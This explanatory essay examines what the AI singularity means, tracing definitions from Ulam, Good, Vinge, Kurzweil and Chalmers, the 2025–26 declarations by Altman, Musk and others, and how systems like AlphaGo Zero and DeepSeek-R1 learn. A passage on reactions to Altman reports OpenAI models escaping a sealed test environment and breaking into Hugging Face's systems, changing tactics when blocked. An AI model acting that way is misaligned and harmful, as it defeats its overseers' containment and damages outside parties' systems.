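# The AI singularity: what it means, and whether it is a near-term concern

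## What is the AI singularity supposed to be?

The AI singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence drives change too fast for humans to predict or control. In the usual account, engineers build a machine about as capable as a person, the machine starts improving itself, and it is soon so far ahead that nobody can follow what it is doing. Writers disagree about which part of this account the term refers to. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century and was long discussed mainly by mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction authors, but it now appears in business news too. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that the singularity had arrived, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that it had not and that Altman did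 not believe it had. The two sides do not share a definition, according to TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026).

The novelist Stephan Talty set out the popular form of the idea in Smithsonian magazine's *What Will Our Society Look Like When Artificial Intelligence Is Everywhere?* (April 2018). He writes that the "takeoff" of artificial general intelligence, "also known as the singularity", would probably bring AI level with human intelligence and then past it within days, or even hours. He defines artificial general intelligence as "a self-teaching system" that does better than people in many different fields. Talty traces the effort to build a thinking machine to June 1956, when a few dozen scientists and mathematicians met at Dartmouth College to discuss how to do it. After decades of false starts, governments and companies were spending billions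 on the effort by 2018, with artificial general intelligence as the ultimate goal. Some of the scientists expected it in about 30 years, he reports, while others spoke of centuries.

### Models, training and general intelligence

Narrow AI does one kind of task. Talty's examples are the software that plans a car's route and the software that recommends products on Amazon. He writes that researchers at the time spoke of hundreds of AIs, each with its own speciality, and that many already outperformed people at it. But a program that plans routes better than any taxi driver cannot recommend a book, and improving its route planning will not give it that ability.

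Most such systems come from machine learning, in which a program derives a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. For example, a programmer who tried to filter junk mail by listing every suspicious phrase would never finish. With machine learning, the programmer sets up a formula that gives each word a number, called a weight, and adds the weights together to score a message. The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless. A second program then feeds in a message that a person has already marked as junk or genuine, compares the score with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the filter works. The formula with its weights is called the model, and adjusting the weights is called training. The models behind modern chatbots have billions of weights and a much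 more complex formula, and they get much of their ability from predicting the next word in a text, but training still reduces an error through small adjustments.

Developers normally stop adjusting the weights before they release a model, so an ordinary chatbot does not get cleverer from its conversations. The phrase "self-teaching" can also hide how much human work goes into training. Talty describes algorithms, "freed from human programmers", training themselves on massive data sets. His example is a Stanford reading test on which two programs, one from the Chinese company Alibaba and one from Microsoft, beat human competitors in early 2018. The programs worked through Wikipedia entries on subjects such as Genghis Khan and the Apollo programme, then answered questions about them. Nobody set their weights by hand, but people designed the models, picked the passages, and wrote the questions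 and answers from which the programs learned. In a stricter sense, self-teaching means gaining ability from data, practice or tasks that the system generates or selects itself, without human-labelled examples. The reading programs were not self-taught in this sense.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. A single system could draft a contract, find the flaw in a proof and plan a building site. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* defines it similarly, as human-level reasoning in any discipline. Talty's definition, unlike these, requires the system to teach itself. A system that was as good as a competent professional at every desk job, but that engineers had to retrain whenever the job changed, would be AGI under the common definition but not under Talty's.

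A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. One of Talty's fictional machines, for example, is thousands of times smarter than the smartest person. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People who study takeoff call it fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or more, so Talty's "days. Or hours" is at the extreme fast end.

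### Four ideas in one passage

Talty's passage combines general ability, self-teaching, a fast takeoff and the singularity. The argument connecting them is that designing AI systems is intellectual work, so a machine that can do intellectual work in general can also design AI systems. It builds a better version of itself, that version makes the next improvement sooner, and the machine surpasses its makers before they can react. The statistician I. J. Good published an argument of this kind in 1965.

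This story requires four things to happen, though, so it is less likely than any one of them. Suppose someone is certain that AGI will come, and gives an 80% chance to each further step, provided that the one before it has happened: that the AGI can teach itself, that its progress is then fast, and that the result outruns human control. These figures are invented, and 80% is a confident estimate, but the chance of the whole story is still only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The calculation leaves out other routes to the same end, which exist because each of the four could happen without the others.

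An AI could have general ability without being able to teach itself. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares working with current AI to working with "a brilliant and extremely well-educated recruit" for whom it is always the first day at the job. If such an AI improved until it equaled people at most tasks but still forgot each day's lessons, it would be AGI on the common definition. Its progress would still depend on its makers, who would have to train each new version. That does not imply that AI would leap ahead within days or that the world would go out of control.

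Some board-game programs can already teach themselves without having general ability. A program can learn Go by playing against itself, with no record of human games to copy, until no person can beat it, but it still cannot read a sentence. Its success changes little outside the game. Andy Nealen, a computer scientist at New York University whom Talty interviewed, thinks machine supremacy has even raised the cultural standing of chess and Go, because the best human players are learning new strategies.

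Speed could come by itself too. Picture a program that designs proteins about as well as a good chemist. Its owners move it to a thousand times as many chips, and a week later its designs are better than any chemist's. That is a very fast rise past the human level, but in one field, and the engineers did it by buying hardware; the program taught itself nothing, and drug trials still take years. (Strictly, the word "takeoff" refers to AI that is already at roughly human level across the board, so a takeoff in the full sense does presuppose general ability. The speed does not.)

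The singularity could in principle arrive without any of the other three. Thousands of narrow tools, all trained by people on human-labelled examples, might each speed up one branch of science or industry. None would be general or suddenly leap ahead, but over a decade or two the combined pace of change might still exceed what governments, courts and schools can follow. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, had something close to this in mind when he told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that the singularity had begun. In the published text of the speech (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*), he says the most important implication is that science as a whole will speed up in the coming years. He relies on AI far more general than the tools in this example, but his claim does not require a machine that suddenly overtakes humanity.

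Talty's phrase "also known as" therefore blurs the difference between a takeoff, which happens to a machine, and a singularity, which happens to the people around it. The blog Noahpinion, introducing the futurist Naam's (2026) essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, treats them as cause and effect, saying that many people in the AI world believe a fast takeoff would create a singularity. The journalist Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, similarly distinguishes the singularity from AGI, which most accounts treat as a milestone that could come first. These distinctions determine what counts as evidence. A model's proof of a difficult theorem is evidence about its mathematical ability, but it doesn't show whether the model could have trained itself or how fast a better one will follow.

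### Five scenes from 2065

Talty spent about a year on the subject and interviewed more than a dozen people, including futurists, philosophers, scientists and cultural psychiatrists. He then wrote five short fictions set in 2065, "ten years after the singularity arrives", and annotated them with the experts' remarks and his own reactions. This puts the singularity in 2055, which is 37 years after he published and fairly close to the shorter of the two estimates he had heard.

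In the first scene, an AI called Alpha 4 asks the United States Supreme Court to declare it a person. The public objects because taxes on the work of AIs pay every citizen $2,300 a month, and an AI with rights might prefer to spend its money on starships. In the second, a woman's wrist-worn assistant picks her dates and has already negotiated her divorce. In the third, medicine run by AI has stretched lives past 150 years. The fourth is set in religious districts whose residents have opted out. They keep their faith and drive their own cars, but they live half as long or less. The last contrasts countries where AIs help to govern well with a dictatorship that executes its prisoners and keeps digital copies of their minds. The AI that protects the regime eventually does the same to the rulers.

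All five scenes begin after the singularity, so they are not evidence about whether it will happen. The interviewees also mostly discuss consequences, including whether a machine could feel or be conscious. Hod Lipson, who directed a robotics laboratory at Columbia University, comes closest to describing a mechanism. He told Talty that AI systems can teach each other, so that when one AI doctor meets a rare case, all the others can learn from it at once, and the rate of learning grows exponentially. Instant sharing is a real advantage over human doctors, but spreading what one machine has found falls some way short of a machine redesigning itself by the hour. Talty cites nobody for the claim about days or hours, and he does not name the scientists behind the estimates of 30 years or centuries. His article is therefore poor evidence on timing, though it does show how the idea reached general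 readers in 2018.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, told Talty that people trying to foresee a superintelligent AI would be like pets trying to anticipate and control their owners. If Lin is right, nobody can describe 2065 in as much detail as Talty does. The scenes work better as a list of present-day hopes and worries about work, love, illness, faith and government than as predictions.

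Talty's experts also disagreed about the danger. Bostrom warned that an AI might treat human bodies as a supply of useful atoms unless it had some reason not to. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of machine learning, expected AIs to find life fascinating and at first to be strongly motivated to protect humans. Most of the people Talty met in the field were sceptical of doom, and by his last interview he was excited. He reports that many researchers consider the heaven-or-hell outcomes "extremely unlikely", like winning a Powerball jackpot. He concludes that people will get the AI "we plan for" rather than the one they dream of or the one they fear.

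Talty applies the jackpot comparison to how things turn out, not to AGI itself. He writes that AGI will come and that it will not leave once it has spread over thousands of computers. He also writes that people always choose the new thing when someone offers it, and gives the nuclear bomb as an example. His conclusion fits badly with his own account of the takeoff. A takeoff that lasted only hours would leave no time for planning once it had started, so "the one we plan for" requires either a slower takeoff than he described or plans finished well in advance.

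Since 2018, single models that handle many kinds of work have replaced the hundreds of specialised AIs in much of the field. Clark credits one such model with most of his examples from mathematics, biology and robotics. AI now also helps to build AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI assistance, and that people were still in control. Some observers no longer expect superintelligence to be decades away. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi sees a substantial chance of it in 2027.

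If "near-term" means within about ten years, 2027 is a near-term date for the singularity and Talty's 2055 never was. Whether to believe any such date depends on matters that Talty takes for granted, including what people mean by the word, how much a machine can learn without human teachers, and whether one improvement would make the next easier or harder. It also depends on how much of the work of building AI machines already do, when forecasters expect them to do the rest, and how earlier forecasts turned out. Some critics reject the whole idea, either because they think it mistakes intelligence for the whole of mind or because they see it as an old religious expectation that the world is about to end. If they are wrong, or only partly right, we still have to decide how much attention the possibility deserves now.

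## What do people mean by "the singularity"?

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity. Writers on technology borrowed the word in the 1950s and have since used it to mean several things, some of which don't involve thinking machines. A claim that the singularity has begun may therefore be true under one definition and false under another.

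### The original texts

The earliest use that people usually cite is in an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to create game theory and the modern computer and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about how accelerating technological progress and changes in the way people live give "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue.

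Ulam does not elaborate, date the conversation or make clear who chose the word "singularity". The sentence does not mention computers, although von Neumann spent his last years on a theory of automata. Just before that sentence, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that people might stop caring about abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". The break they discussed may have had as much to do with people's interests as with the power of their tools. On this definition, the singularity is an event in human history that any technology could bring about.

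The statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, though some catalogues date it 1966) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defines this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better ones, and Good writes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People often omit that proviso when they quote him; organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, for example, ends the sentence just before it.

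Good's ultraintelligent machine beats the best novelist, the best judge and the best engineer before the explosion starts, so an AGI that only equalled people would not qualify. But his argument relies only on the machine's ability to design machines. A machine that was brilliant at this but hopeless at novels could start the same loop without being ultraintelligent in Good's sense. That ability could therefore arrive years before the machine Good defined, which matters to anyone watching for the explosion.

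The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge connected the word "singularity" with Good's machine. In an essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) quotes both Ulam's sentence and Good's definition. He thinks von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, but for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he argues, there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. In his view, Good recognized that machine intelligence could run away but did not pursue the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

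Vinge defines the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He bases his expectation of one on an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the real world. Humans try things out in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. An intelligence that could run those mental trials much faster still would leave humans behind, as humans left other animals behind.

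Vinge lists four ways it might come about. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might do the same. People might work through computer interfaces so intimate that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge suspects that the human-machine route is much easier than pure AI, because nature has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He remarks that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. An "AI singularity" is therefore only part of what he had in mind.

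Vinge also separates two kinds of superhuman mind. A mind like ours running a million times faster would have "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would require a different kind of mind. To illustrate the gap, he asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Given enough time, people could in principle follow the reasoning of the weak kind but not the strong kind, and the strong kind best supports his claim about discarded models.

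The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a general audience. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes the singularity as a period rather than a moment, during which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. It culminates in a merger of human and machine intelligence, which Kurzweil places around 2045, according to Shivam. In Good's account machines leave humans behind, but Kurzweil's singularity could happen even if people kept up with every new machine, for example through brain implants.

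In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. He uses "AI" to mean a system of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" to mean one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is something like a war that ends research or a decision to stop. The step from AI to AI+ depends on an "extendible method", a way of making intelligent systems that people can improve so that it produces more intelligent ones. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't an extendible method because parents can't improve the process to produce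 greater intelligence.

Whether or not its premises are true, Chalmers's version is useful as a definition because it names a result, AI++, and separates it from how long it takes to get there. Writers still differ on what they compare the machines with. Good compares the machine with any one person. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who treat "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as the same thing, compare the resulting systems with "biological humanity as a whole". A system could outdo every individual scientist and still fall short of what all the world's scientists achieve together.

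### Three schools that do not fit together

By 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researched the risks of advanced AI and held strong views on the singularity, was frustrated with people who mixed these ideas up. He sorts the ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

He calls Kurzweil's school "accelerating change". Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people who expect the next fifty years to bring only as much change as the last fifty underestimate what is coming. Its stronger claim is that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive.

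Vinge represents the "event horizon" school, named after the boundary of a black hole, which no signal from inside can cross. Every invention so far has come from human brains, and the school argues that once something smarter does the inventing, the future will be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, just as nobody could predict the next move of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, without playing as well as Deep Blue.

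Yudkowsky puts Good and himself in the "intelligence explosion" school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence can lead to further technology that raises it again. The strong version of the claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led to an average of 0.9 more, the process would die out after about ten improvements in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). If each led to 1.1 more, the process would keep growing until it ran into physical limits.

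The core claims support one another, and a person can hold all of them, but the strong claims contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends the historical curve of computing power to 2099, and the curve passes the level of a smarter-than-human machine in 2045. On the strong event-horizon view, her curve after 2045 is worthless, because she is trying to predict a mind better than her own. On the strong explosion view, her curve is far too low, because after 2045 the designers think at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. The strong explosion and event-horizon claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out. "It will climb to superintelligence before it reaches physical limits" is a prediction about what superhuman minds will do, which the strong event-horizon claim rules out.

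The event-horizon claim, in its strong form, is the weakest of the three. People can sometimes predict a result without knowing the steps that lead to it. A spectator cannot predict Deep Blue's next move, but can safely bet that it would beat her if they played. Similarly, a forecaster might know that a superhuman chemist would find better batteries without knowing which ones. This objection does not affect Vinge's more modest point that forecasts would fail if they assumed humans were still making the decisions.

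Yudkowsky also says a definition needs premises and a conclusion. He rejects an older proposal, that the singularity is the time when technology develops fastest, because nothing follows from it. Ulam's sentence would fail the same test, since it describes how things appear and gives no argument. Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word, although Vinge quotes Ulam's use of it 35 years earlier.

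### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The literal mathematical sense is stricter than the others because it requires a quantity to become infinite at a particular date. Exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at equal intervals, does not meet that requirement. Something that doubles every five years is about a million times as large after a century, but it is still finite.

The curve y = 1/(T − t), a hyperbola, does have such a date. Here t is the present time and T is a fixed future date. If T is ten years away, y doubles over the next five years because the remaining time halves. It doubles again in two and a half years, then in one and a quarter. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the ten years.

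The difference comes from the strength of the feedback. In exponential growth, the yearly gain is proportional to the quantity itself (dy/dt = ky, where k is the rate), like savings at a fixed interest rate. In hyperbolic growth, it is proportional to the square of the quantity (dy/dt = y²), as if the bank raised the interest rate in proportion to the balance.

Chalmers describes a process that would have this form, which he calls a speed explosion. Suppose that engineers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that the engineers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, and the two after that take six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to four years, after which the speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. Chalmers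 distinguishes this from an intelligence explosion because programs could think faster without thinking better.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so an equation that predicts infinity at a date like T must stop being true by then. In the classic example, *Doomsday* (1960), Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve very close to this hyperbola to some two thousand years of world population and found that it went to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow around 1970, and there are now a little over eight billion people.

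The release dates of AI models show a similar pattern. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next frontier model and 73 to the one after, according to Forbes figures that Shivam reports. Each gap was about 0.4 times the one before. If that had continued, the next gaps would have been 29, 12 and 5 days, and Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within about seven weeks. Instead, the average gap across 2026 was roughly 60 days. Release dates are a poor measure of capability, since companies decide partly for marketing reasons what counts as a new version. But it is right to test whether the intervals keep shrinking, because growth with a constant doubling time is only exponential, and a singularity in the strict sense requires doubling times that shrink towards zero as a particular date approaches.

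Of the definitions above, only the speed explosion needs such a curve. Good's definition requires machines to end up far ahead of people, which could happen even if each improvement were smaller than the last and progress eventually stopped. Chalmers's three steps could each take decades. Kurzweil says that his growth rates stay finite, and that the change will only look like a rupture to people with today's limited understanding. Vinge writes of an "exponential runaway", but he also suggests that each generation of minds would create the next "on a still-shorter time scale", which is closer to a hyperbola. Yudkowsky says that his chain reaction stops at physical limits.

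Ulam's adjective, "essential", may even suggest that he didn't mean growth to infinity. In the mathematics of complex numbers, 1/(T − t) has a kind of singularity called a pole, near which the function grows without limit. Near an essential singularity, a function takes almost every possible value over and over again, however close one comes to the point. If Ulam meant the term strictly, he was describing behaviour that becomes wild, which suits his sentence about human affairs, but he may just have liked the sound of the word.

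### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

Altman's June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" and goes on to describe progress as one smooth exponential curve. In Yudkowsky's scheme, the event horizon is Vinge's idea, the takeoff is Good's and the smooth curve is Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky called this kind of mixture "Singularity paste".

The rest of the essay is more cautious than its opening. Fortune (2025) described Altman as expecting a slow, or at least "slowish", takeoff. Altman wrote that scientists already reported being two or three times more productive with AI, and that progress would accelerate if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month. He called this a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, different from an AI system rewriting its own code with no human involved.

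An exponential curve, however gentle, gives no reason to say that the singularity began in one year rather than another, because every stretch of the curve has the same shape. As Altman himself observes, growth always looks almost flat behind us and almost vertical ahead. That was true in 1995 and would be equally true in 2055.

These declarations became more frequent in 2026. On 20 May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity" and described recent progress in AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Elon Musk had been saying since January that the singularity was here, according to *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026), and he posted it again on 22 July. Altman made his podcast remark three days later, and Clark gave his speech to the IMF in October.

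Musk's reason, as Axios quotes it, was that "AI is already superhuman at many things". That is true, but Good's definition requires superiority at everything. Hassabis's foothills metaphor fits every definition, because it implies that we have not reached the singularity and may still be far from it. Clark's emphasis on the pace of science as a whole puts him closest to von Neumann and Ulam. Altman's remark is the hardest to assess because he gave no definition on the podcast.

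Three press articles on Altman's claim explain the singularity differently. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes it as AI that surpasses humans. Axios describes it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, and The Week as an inflection point after which people can no longer keep up with AI's self-improvement. In November, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) gathered the views of six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers on the singularity, although most of the definitions don't include consciousness. Vinge's comes closest, with its reference to computers that are "awake".

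Shivam reports that Business Insider asked several researchers whether Altman was right. Stuart Russell said he wasn't, citing Altman's own timetable. The month before the podcast, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If the singularity means AI research that runs itself, that forecast contradicts the claim that it had already arrived in July 2026. This is a good argument against Altman if he was using Good's definition. It doesn't apply if he meant the smooth curve described in his essay, but then he was claiming much less than his listeners probably understood.

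Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." That is true under the definitions of Good, Vinge and Chalmers, which all require a mind beyond the human level, but not under that of von Neumann and Ulam, for whom fast enough progress would be the singularity.

The evidence in the summer of 2026 favoured the sceptics on the question of a closed loop. In an article otherwise sympathetic to the declarations, Axios reported in August that the industry had yet to achieve full recursive self-improvement. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the enormous computing facilities that training requires. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep building on what they learn in use.

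James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, was the only one of the group to agree with Altman. He argued that AI had already "slipped from our control", citing the breach that OpenAI had disclosed days before the podcast. In that breach, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over several days by the attacker, which changed tactics whenever something blocked its way. This was a serious loss of control over particular systems, but the Morris worm also escaped its author's control in 1988 and disabled thousands of computers, and it was not a singularity by anyone's definition. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge told Fortune that the models had never departed from their assigned objective of scoring as highly as possible.

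Some of the replies add a condition that is not in the original texts, that the AI must have goals of its own. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group said that part of a genuine singularity would be AI "setting its own goals", and the economist Ajay Agrawal objected that AI systems "do not want anything". Good's machine could design its successor without wanting anything, because somebody asked it to, and human intelligence would still fall behind. Whether an AI has its own goals matters a great deal to how dangerous the result would be, but much less to whether it would happen.

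In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that, as far as he knows, none of the people claiming the singularity has arrived have defined the term, and nobody except him has asked them to. He argues that if it had arrived, employers would not still be boasting that AI had let them cut staff and then quietly hiring people again, a pattern he calls the "Klarna Effect". He also argues that people would no longer be able to turn the machines off. According to The Week, he thinks they still can, and that mainly greed stops them.

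Marcus concedes more in his second argument than he seems to intend. In July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies signed a statement asking governments to prepare ways of slowing development. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Shivam. If everyone could stop but no one will stop first, people may not have control in practice. Vinge expected this in 1993, when he wrote that the competitive advantage of each advance in automation was so compelling that a law against it would merely ensure that somebody else got there first. Still, this is a failure of coordination that companies and governments could fix with a treaty, and it does not show that machine intelligence has escaped human control.

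Better measurements of AI would not by themselves settle the dispute. Live Science reported that on 24 July the best model scored 30.2% on a general-ability test of unfamiliar tasks, where people score close to 100%. Such a score bears on whether AGI is near, but it does not show who is designing the next model or whether courts and parliaments can keep up. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, holds both that AGI has effectively arrived and that talk of the singularity is "made up".

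Agreement on a test would help, but it might not be enough. When TechCentral asked two South African experts about Altman's claim, they reached different conclusions even though they agreed on the test.

Bostrom doubts that anyone could recognise the moment. He compares it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the event horizon without noticing, although there is no way back from then on. The comparison works for definitions that involve a point of no return, because people would find out whether they could still turn back only when they tried. It works less well for Good's definition, because a laboratory would have records of whether a machine had designed its own successor. The definitions therefore differ in how soon anyone could know that they had been met.

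| Definition | What would have to be observed | Could people check it at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as reported by Ulam | Technology changes so fast that human affairs cannot go on as before | Barely; historians would have to judge |
| Good | A machine far surpasses everyone at all intellectual work and designs better machines | Yes, from tests and laboratory records, if outsiders can see them |
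| Vinge | A mind beyond the human level, by any of four routes, after which human-based forecasts fail | The mind, probably; the failed forecasts only later |
| Kurzweil | Human and machine intelligence merge, and life changes irreversibly | The merger, yes; irreversibility, no |
| Chalmers | A system as far beyond the best human as that human is beyond a mouse | That it was ahead, yes; how far ahead would be hard for humans to measure |
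| Altman's "gentle" version | AI speeds up research along a smooth curve | The speed-up, yes; a starting date, no |
| Strict mathematical sense | Doubling times keep shrinking towards a fixed date | The shrinking, yes; infinity, never |

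## How far can a machine teach itself?

Talty's definition of AGI requires a machine that can teach itself, and Good's argument requires one that can improve other machines. Programs now do limited versions of both. In May 2026 Google said it regularly used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and revise computer programs, to help design the next generation of its AI chips. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, the small, fast memory that holds data a computer is likely to need again. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the same job had taken people months of concerted work. These are the company's claims about its own product, and people still chose the problems and decided what would count as a better answer.

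### Hidden words and self-play

Most of what a language model can do starts with self-supervised learning, in which the training data contain their own answers. A program shows the model the start of a sentence that somebody wrote and has it predict the next word. Training then corrects the weights as it did for the junk-mail filter, but the filter needed a person to label every message. Here the answer is the next word in the sentence, so a twenty-word sentence provides nineteen exercises without anyone labelling it. Other versions have the model predict words hidden in the middle of a sentence.

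People still supply all the text. Self-supervised learning only half meets the strict definition of self-teaching, because it needs no human labels but the system does not generate or select its own data. The training also makes a model better at continuing a text as a person would have, which is different from being right. The text may also run out. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) cites a projection that developers will have trained leading models on all publicly available human text by 2028.

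Self-play needs no human examples. The classic case is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) explains that AlphaGo learned partly from the moves of human experts and partly from playing itself, while AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules.

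Its neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. At first both are close to random. Before each move, the program runs a search, trying out a move, then a reply, then a reply to that. The search uses the network's probabilities to choose which lines to examine and its win estimates to judge how good each line is. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds a better move than the network would have picked immediately.

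The program plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules determine a winner. Training then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its win estimates closer to the actual result. Suppose the network gives a move a 5% probability, but the search shows that it captures a large group of stones. After training, the network might give such moves 20%. The next search will spend more of its time on them and look further ahead, so it will find still better moves, which become the next training data.

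AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, with many games running at once. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported that it then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. After 40 days it was stronger than every earlier version. A version that the researchers trained on human games for comparison learned faster at first but ended up weaker.

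The exact rules of Go made this possible. They specify what the board will look like after any move, so the program could search ahead without error. They also determine who has won, so no expert had to judge the games. Since a computer can apply the rules almost instantly, the program could get feedback from millions of complete games. To learn medicine this way, a program would need a simulator that predicted exactly how a patient would respond to each drug.

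*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the aim as superhuman performance "with no human input". That is a fair description of the training data, but people designed the network, the search and the training procedure. Gary Marcus warned at the time that the design might contain its programmers' implicit knowledge of how to build machines for problems like Go. DeepMind partly answered him with AlphaZero, which used the same approach to master chess and the Japanese game shogi, but those games also have exact rules. A later program, MuZero, learned to play without being given the rules, but it still received the result of each game from the game software.

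### Answers that a program can check

A program can check a language model's answers to algebra problems, even though the model cannot play algebra against itself like a game. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is based on this idea. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. AlphaGo Zero also learned this way, with wins as the reward.

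DeepSeek first built a version called R1-Zero by taking a model that had already learned from human text and training it on questions with known answers, without showing it how to reason. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a program used simple rules to set the reward. It compared the model's final answer with the correct one, or ran the code the model had written. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers.

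The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each attempt's score is its reward's distance from the average in standard deviations, so the right ones get (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the words of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight are right or all eight wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

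R1-Zero improved throughout this training. It began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). But the starting model had learned from human text that contains a lot of worked reasoning, so it's hard to tell how much of this behaviour was new and how much the rewards just made more frequent.

R1-Zero's reasoning also mixed languages and was hard to read, because its rewards didn't depend on readability. To fix this, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and trained on those first, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains. It then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected examples, about 800,000 in one stage. In the last stage, a second neural network rewarded the kinds of answers people prefer. DeepSeek thus went back to human examples and preferences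 wherever a simple rule couldn't judge the result.

### Models that set their own exercises

DeepSeek's researchers still had to supply the questions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write the questions as well as answer them. Each exercise has a short computer program, an input and the program's output. For example, a program that reverses words turns "stop" into "pots". The model sees two of these parts and has to work out the third. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives the output shown, or write the program from several inputs and their outputs. In each case the answer key comes from running the code.

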